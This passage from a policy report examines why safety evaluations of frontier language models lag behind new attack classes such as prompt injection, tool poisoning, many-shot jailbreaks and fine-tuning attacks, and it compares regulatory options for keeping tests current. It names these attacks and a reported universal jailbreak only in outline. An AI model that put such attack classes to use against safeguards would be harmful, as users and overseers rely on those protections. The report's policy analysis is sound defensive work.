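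Fear of lawsuits could lead a company to withhold a bad test result until it has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They use this to explain why developers might ignore reports from outsiders, but the same concern would apply to publishing bad results. There is no direct evidence that any developer has delayed publishing a result for this reason. Outsiders can't tell a company that tested early and waited to publish from one that didn't test until its defense was ready.

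### Keeping scores comparable

Adding a new attack to an existing test changes what the score means, which makes it harder to show progress from one model to the next. There is little direct evidence that developers leave old tests alone for this reason, and their behavior mostly counts against it. Anthropic dropped its metric for direct injection and OpenAI retired its connector test, even though both changes made it harder to compare models over time.

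A narrower version of this explanation fits the evidence better. An attack class that needs its own test, such as indirect injection, can be added without changing the old scores. GCG and tool poisoning are more likely to go into an existing collection of attacks, and no developer has published a clear separate figure for either. The scarcity of scores for many-shot jailbreaking also fits, although Meta published one in 2024.

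This pattern could come from how developers present their results, since a combined score can hide an attack that they have tested for years. Developers can also avoid the problem by running the old and new tests once on the same model.

### Access and time for outside testers

Outside testers who get only a few days with a model are likely to rely on attacks they already have rather than build a test for a new class, particularly one that needs long conversations or a training run. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks, and that several groups may share one connection to the model with a cap on its use.

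The published record of testing times is patchy. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used Claude to collect the durations that developers and testers have disclosed, then spot-checked the results. They include the following:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
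| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline, because although the shortest period is recent, GPT-4.5's was already only a week. All are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Many of the tests measured dangerous abilities rather than resistance to attacks, and periods that developers don't disclose may differ.

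Even a longer test can go wrong for technical reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists software errors that appear only after hours of testing, updates that invalidate earlier results, and companies that switch to a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling the testers. An attack's measured success rate may then combine results from more than one version of the model.

Developers also decide who can test their models before release. Apollo Research (2026), which does such testing, describes this access as voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", which could make them cautious about publishing embarrassing results. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before launch. The institute can still find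 problems after launch, but it lost the chance to influence the safeguards beforehand.

Good access can affect how soon an attack class is taken up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that also worked on agents over several turns.

But limited access before release can't explain why there are no benchmarks for attacks that anyone can run after release. Anyone with API access could have tested many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, and Qi and colleagues needed only a public fine-tuning service for their attack. Early access matters more for whether results arrive in time to change a product.

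### Why developers keep tests private

A full test set is also a collection of working attacks, so publishing it could help criminals. The Frontier Model Forum therefore plans to share some tools only within trusted groups. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe further risks of giving outsiders deeper access. Someone who can examine a safety classifier may learn how to get past it, and that knowledge could leak. A tester who works for several companies could carry trade secrets between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

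Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can control what trusted testers see and do. It can let them inspect parts of the model's internal activity through an API without handing over the model. It can also set their accounts to expire, record every action, and show sensitive documents only in a secure room. The researchers think such measures, many routine in other industries, can probably deal with most of the risk, though they acknowledge that some newer privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for large-scale use. In June 2026, Anthropic committed to giving selected US government partners early access to its most advanced models and the safeguards around them.

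Trusted access solves only part of the problem, because customers and other researchers still can't see the results. A developer can publish a success rate for an attack class without publishing the prompts, as OpenAI did for Fake Chain-of-Thought. The rate could show attackers which model to target, but a company could wait to publish it until it has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar rules for nondisclosure agreements. Researchers would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period.

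### Too few cases to separate the causes

The table compares six attack classes on all six explanations. Some entries are judgment calls, particularly on cost.

| | GCG | Indirect injection | Tool poisoning | Many-shot | Multi-turn | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did products expose it at publication? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through APIs and open models | Yes | Yes |
| Is it cheap to run and score? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
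| Who found it? | Mostly academics | Outsiders | Outsiders | A developer | A developer's researchers | Mostly academics |
| Did the first separate figure come with a defense? | No clear figure | Yes | No known figure | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Would it fit into an existing test? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can outsiders test it on closed models? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an API | Yes | Only through a fine-tuning service |
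| **Time to first public benchmark** | 6–7 months | 10 months | Under 5 months | 7 months if LongSafetyBench counts | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Time to first developer's figure** | Unclear | 17–23 months | Over 17 months | Under 4 months | Under 29 months | 22 months |

Products were exposed to almost every attack class from the start, so exposure alone can't explain why the delays differ. Classes that are cheaper to run generally entered benchmarks sooner. But the three classes with the shortest known benchmark delays would also fit into an existing test, and two of them are the cheapest to run, so either low cost or fit with existing tests could explain the order.

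Even if each of the six explanations were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^6 = 64 possible combinations of answers, and six attack classes can cover at most six of them. To isolate one cause, a researcher would want two classes that differ only in that respect, and no pair in the table does. The causes also affect each other. For example, a company that launches an agent has more reason to build a defense and measure it, and has a system card in which to report the result.

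Dates for each developer would help explain these differences more than a longer list of attack classes would. If only some companies sold a product exposed to a given attack, researchers could compare their delays with those of the other companies for that same attack. Developers would need to disclose when they first heard of an attack, first tested it and first deployed a fix, so that researchers could distinguish late testing from late publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would supply some of these dates by collecting jailbreak reports, coordinating fixes and publishing the time to fix for each model.

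The automated conversion tools that appeared in 2026 make it much less work to add text jailbreaks to a benchmark but do little for fine-tuning attacks. If the work required was the main obstacle, the benchmark delay should now shrink for new text jailbreaks and stay about the same for fine-tuning attacks. A clearinghouse could also investigate this by attaching a ready-made test to a randomly chosen half of its reports and checking whether developers publish results on those attacks sooner.

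## Whether regulators should require evaluations to keep pace

Developers and benchmark makers have mostly decided for themselves how soon to test a new attack. Governments have begun to regulate how developers evaluate their most capable models and could set the pace instead, but so far they have done little of this. No major law or bill lists attacks that developers must test. A Chinese standard specifies how often to refresh test questions, the European Union relies on a general clause about the state of the art, and the laws in California and New York mostly require developers to publish what they do.

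### The European Union's general clause

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

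"Standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict, because a new attack has no standardized test. Tool poisoning, for example, was public for more than four months before any benchmark covered it. A developer that used only standardized tests during that time would not have tested for it. Improvising a test would have made the developer's evaluation more up to date but less standardized.

It is also unclear whose practice counts as the state of the art. By September 2026, benchmarks for tool poisoning had been available to researchers for a year, but no developer was known to have published a separate figure for it. A developer that ignored those benchmarks fell short if the phrase refers to the best available research. If it refers to what leading companies do, the standard requires a new test only once those companies have adopted it. The article also requires developers to document their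 tests but not to publish them, so a developer could comply fully without giving its customers a figure.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of what safeguards should withstand. Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but the Code sets no deadline for testing models against a newly published attack.

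According to the compliance site RiskTemplate (May 2026), fines under the EU AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act doesn't define up-to-date tests, so the Commission would have to establish what they were before fining a developer for outdated ones.

### China's monthly refresh

China has the most specific rule on how often tests must change. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers AI services offered to the public and supports the process for registering them with the government.

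A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 kinds of risky content, from inciting subversion to age discrimination, with at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates at least once a week.

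The monthly update is less binding than it looks. It first appeared in the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the national technical committee TC260 released in February 2024. Under that document, providers "shall" update the bank in a timely manner and "should" do so monthly, but a provider could fail a "should" provision and still get a clean overall result. The 2025 standard uses firmer wording but puts it in an appendix marked "for reference". In a note with its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

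The standard also sorts questions by the content of the answer and does not specify methods of attack. A provider could replace a hundred questions every month without ever trying a jailbreak. The standard sets no minimum number of questions to replace either, so changing one might count as an update.

Under a separate requirement, providers must monitor what users type for injection, data theft and adversarial attacks. An assessor checks compliance by looking for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks, and logs. The assessor doesn't have to attack the model and measure how often it fails.

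### State laws and bills in Congress

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI also describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency and incident-reporting laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year, but it does not specify which attacks to test. A developer whose framework relied on jailbreaks from 2024 could apparently comply by publishing and following that framework.

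The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. The Commerce Department would license independent organizations to assess the largest developers. An applicant would have to explain how its benchmarks and methods would "keep pace" with changes in how developers build frontier models. The department would have to revoke the license if new technology made those methods obsolete. It would also review its own rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year.

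This makes the tester responsible for staying current, and a tester that falls behind could lose its business. However, the bill covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It would not normally cover a prompt injection that steals one customer's email, even if the attack worked on every agent on the market.

An older Senate bill would tie testing to the techniques attackers use. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy program before release. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, the program's adversarial testing would have to match or exceed real-world jailbreaking techniques. That standard would change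 as attacks changed, provided the testers could find out what attackers were using.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The comparison mentions no list of attacks or update schedule in any of the three. A test before release also can't include an attack published a month later, when people are already using the model.

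Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration already runs something close to a licensing system for new models, in near-total secrecy and without a law authorizing it. If so, government testers may be trying very recent attacks, but customers have no way to know whether they are.

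| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it fixes about keeping tests current |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | A general standard ("state of the art") |
| GB/T 45654-2025, China | In force | An interval: monthly for questions, weekly for keywords |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Enacted | Nothing about attacks |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | A general standard for licensed testers |
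| S. 2938 | Bill | A general standard tied to real-world jailbreaks |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Bill and discussion draft | Testing before release, with no known list or interval |

### Four ways to write the rule

A regulator could publish a fixed list of attacks, require developers to refresh their tests at set intervals, require tests that reflect the state of the art, or give developers a deadline to test each new attack after its disclosure. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published on 2 April 2024, shows how differently these rules would have worked if each had already been in force that January.

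A regulator's list of attacks drawn up in late 2023 would probably have included GCG and some well-known prompt templates. It might also have included the short version of many-shot jailbreaking, which standard safety training stopped. A developer could then have passed with a model that failed against the 256-shot version, and the regulator would have had to amend the list to require testing against it. A list has the advantage that everyone knows what it requires. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard works this way, though its makers plan to revise it.

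With a refresh every January, developers would have added the attack in January 2025, nine months after its publication. They would have had plenty of time to prepare, but nothing would have required them to add it sooner.

A regulator applying a "state of the art" clause could have argued in May 2024 that a serious evaluation of a model with a long context window had to include the attack. A developer could have replied that no standard test for it existed. The clause would have covered the attack from the first day, but nobody would have known when a developer was violating it.

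A three-month deadline would have expired on 2 July 2024. Meta published its result later that month, so even the fastest known developer would have been slightly late, unless testing without publication was enough. The deadline gives the clearest answer of the four, but someone must first decide that a new class of attack exists and when the three months began.

### How long an interval leaves an attack untested

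Suppose a regulator requires a refresh every T months, and a benchmark maker needs d months to turn a published attack into a test. Attacks appear at random times. Once a test is ready, it waits for the next refresh, which is T/2 months away on average. The average wait is therefore:

average wait = d + T/2

The longest wait is d + T, for a test that is ready just after a refresh. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

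| Refresh interval (T) | Time to build the test (d) | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months |

Faster conversion makes little difference when a benchmark refreshes annually. Cutting conversion time from two months to two weeks saves 1.5 months, while moving from annual to quarterly refreshes saves 4.5 months. Automated conversion therefore helps most when a benchmark already refreshes often.

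The average wait also determines how many attack classes are missing from the tests at any time. If one new class appears every two months, an average wait of 8 months leaves four classes missing on a typical day, while a wait of 2.5 months leaves between one and two.

Customers may wait longer than this, because developers usually publish results when they release a model. If a developer releases a model every four months, on a schedule unrelated to the refreshes, the wait grows by two months on average. With quarterly refreshes and d = 1, customers would then see a figure after 4.5 months. A regulator could avoid the extra wait by requiring developers to update the system cards of models still in use, as OpenAI did voluntarily for GPT-5.6.

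Some benchmarks already add new attacks faster than an annual rule would require, as they did with GCG and tool poisoning. Such a rule would have made more difference to developers' reports, which took well over a year to include their first figures on indirect injection and fine-tuning attacks. Requiring developers to test for new attacks and report the results would therefore probably help more than requiring benchmarks to include them.

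### Two precedents from cybersecurity

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix software flaws on a public list by set deadlines. The default deadlines were two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021. CISA adds a flaw to the list only if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and it has a clear remedy, such as a patch.

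Requiring evidence keeps the list short, and a rule on AI attacks could do the same, since many published jailbreaks work poorly. Setting a deadline for every paper would waste testers' time and let anyone trigger a new deadline by posting a trivial variation of an attack. A regulator could instead add a class of attack only after an independent team had made it work on, say, two current models.

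The other two conditions are harder to copy. Software flaws get ID numbers, but nobody assigns them to classes of attacks on models, and reasonable people can date GCG to either 2020 or 2023. Many attacks on models also have no complete fix. Developers could not have honestly met a two-week deadline to fix many-shot jailbreaking, but they could have met a deadline to test it and publish the result.

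A patch usually keeps working, but a new model can lose resistance that its predecessor had, as Claude Fable 5.1 may have done with persuasion attacks. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for each class of attack on every release.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to attack the firm and how they work. A red team then tries similar methods on the firm's live systems. The law doesn't need to list attacks because the testers design each exercise around current threats.

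This would suit AI agents well, because an attack's success depends heavily on the product around the model. A team could test a company's actual email assistant with the kinds of prompt injection in use at the time. The company would also be less tempted to prepare for a known set of prompts.

Three years is far too long for language models, however, because most would be obsolete before their second test. By the same formula, a new method would wait 18 months on average for the next exercise, even if the testers needed no time to prepare. Each exercise is also specific to one firm, so results are hard to compare, and firms generally keep them confidential. Threat-led testing can therefore improve a product's defenses without helping customers choose between products.

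### The case for a duty

Outdated tests can make a weak model look strong, as Fang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 showed. If customers can't tell a current test from an old one, a developer that pays for current tests may only look worse than its competitors. Requiring all developers to use current tests would remove that disadvantage.

The people an attack harms often have no say in which AI system is used. The victim of a prompt injection may be someone whose data is in a company's files but who never chose the company's assistant or saw its system card.

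Voluntary testing also varies greatly between companies, as their prompt injection reports from spring 2026 showed. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups, including FAR.AI, argued more broadly that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent evaluations.

The best argument against a reporting requirement is that voluntary reporting has improved quickly, at least on prompt injection. For developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a requirement might mostly add paperwork. But an average improvement doesn't help the customers of companies that still publish nothing, and a requirement would matter most for those companies. It would also cover attack classes that even the more open developers leave out, such as tool poisoning.

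### Training to the test

Once a test becomes compulsory, developers have a strong reason to train their models to pass it. The model may then resist the tested prompts but remain vulnerable to other attacks of the same kind. China's standard suggests that providers use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retest it. If they use the same questions both times, the second score is weak evidence of how the model handles new ones.

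Regulators would want developers to do some training to the test. If a rule on many-shot jailbreaking led every developer to train against it, users would be safer. But developers might train on only a few prompts. To discourage this, testers could use new prompts from the same class of attack each time and keep them secret until the test is over. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues' experiments with JBDistill suggest this is practical.

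Fresh prompts don't help if they all use the same trick as the old ones. The rule would have to require variety within each class, which is harder to specify than the number of questions.

### Spreading attacks

An official list of working attacks would help criminals, particularly if it showed how often each attack succeeds against each model. The added risk is probably small for attacks that are already public, and a regulator could keep the prompts secret.

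A deadline could also encourage secrecy. If the countdown starts when someone publishes an attack, a developer gains time by persuading the researcher not to publish, and some bounty programs already require nondisclosure agreements. To remove this incentive, the countdown would also have to start when a developer receives a private report, and someone outside the company would have to record the date. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could keep that record.

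### Cost to small developers

A large company can hire people to add tests every month, but a start-up or university group may not be able to. Legislators can deal with much of this by exempting smaller developers. The July FRONTIER Act requires independent assessment only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending have lighter duties, including a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

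Exemptions also leave gaps. An attacker can choose an exempt developer's model, and a small company can release a model that people download widely. The July bill would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. If capable models became cheaper to build, more of them could fall outside the rules, and the department would need Congress to act to cover them again.

For attacks that take few resources to run, shared tests would help more than exemptions. If a public body converted each new text jailbreak into a test once, every developer could use it. This would help little with fine-tuning attacks, because each developer would still need a separate training run for each model.

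### Losing comparable scores

Frequent changes to a test make it hard to tell whether models are improving, as the two MLCommons versions showed. A regulator could largely solve this problem by requiring both a stable and a changing set of tests, as Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest for benchmarks, and having developers run the old and new versions side by side whenever a test changes. This raises costs, but much less than building a new test does.

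### Slow rulemaking

Laws take much longer to change than attacks do. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its first rules and developers a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress wrote a list of attacks into either bill, the list would be badly out of date before anyone had to use it.

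Legislators can avoid this by writing the duty into law and leaving the list of attacks to someone else. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing expert organizations instead of putting detailed technical standards in the statute. China's experience supports this approach to some extent. The 2025 standard took effect twenty months after the 2024 document was released, and the minimum size of the question bank stayed at 2,000 questions. But providers were supposed to refresh the questions every month throughout, so the tests could change before the new standard took effect.

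Delegation works only if competent people can take on the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, points out that the proposed evaluations and audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether that bill would give its regulator enough capacity. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier draft from the same sponsors would have authorized $100 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

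Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about AI security in general. They call the gap between threats and governance "structural as well as temporal", because some defenses require institutions to cooperate in ways that current arrangements don't provide for. If that is right, a shorter deadline alone won't help much. For example, a rule that requires tests within three months of disclosure would have no effect if nobody is responsible for deciding that a new attack class exists.

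This is the most serious objection to a broad duty, but it applies less to attack testing than to some other evaluations because researchers already have working tests for most of the attack classes discussed so far. Scoring remains a weakness, since scoring errors could cause a developer to pass or fail a legal threshold. A regulator could more easily defend requiring developers to publish their results than requiring a particular score.

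### A narrower duty

These objections do not rule out a duty to test and report that covers only large developers and a short list of independently confirmed attack classes. Developers would have perhaps three months after a class was listed to publish a result for each model they still sold, using prompts they had not trained on. They would not have to reach a set score or defend against the attack by a deadline. The main expense would be employing permanent staff to maintain the list, confirm new attacks and prepare tests.

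If a government isn't ready to pay for that, it could start by requiring more information in system cards. A developer would list the attack classes it tested, the publication date of the newest one, and any well-known classes it left out. The requirement would need no official list or deadline, and a developer could meet it in an afternoon. Customers would still have to judge whether the omissions mattered, but they could distinguish a model that resisted a recent attack from one that had never been tested against it.
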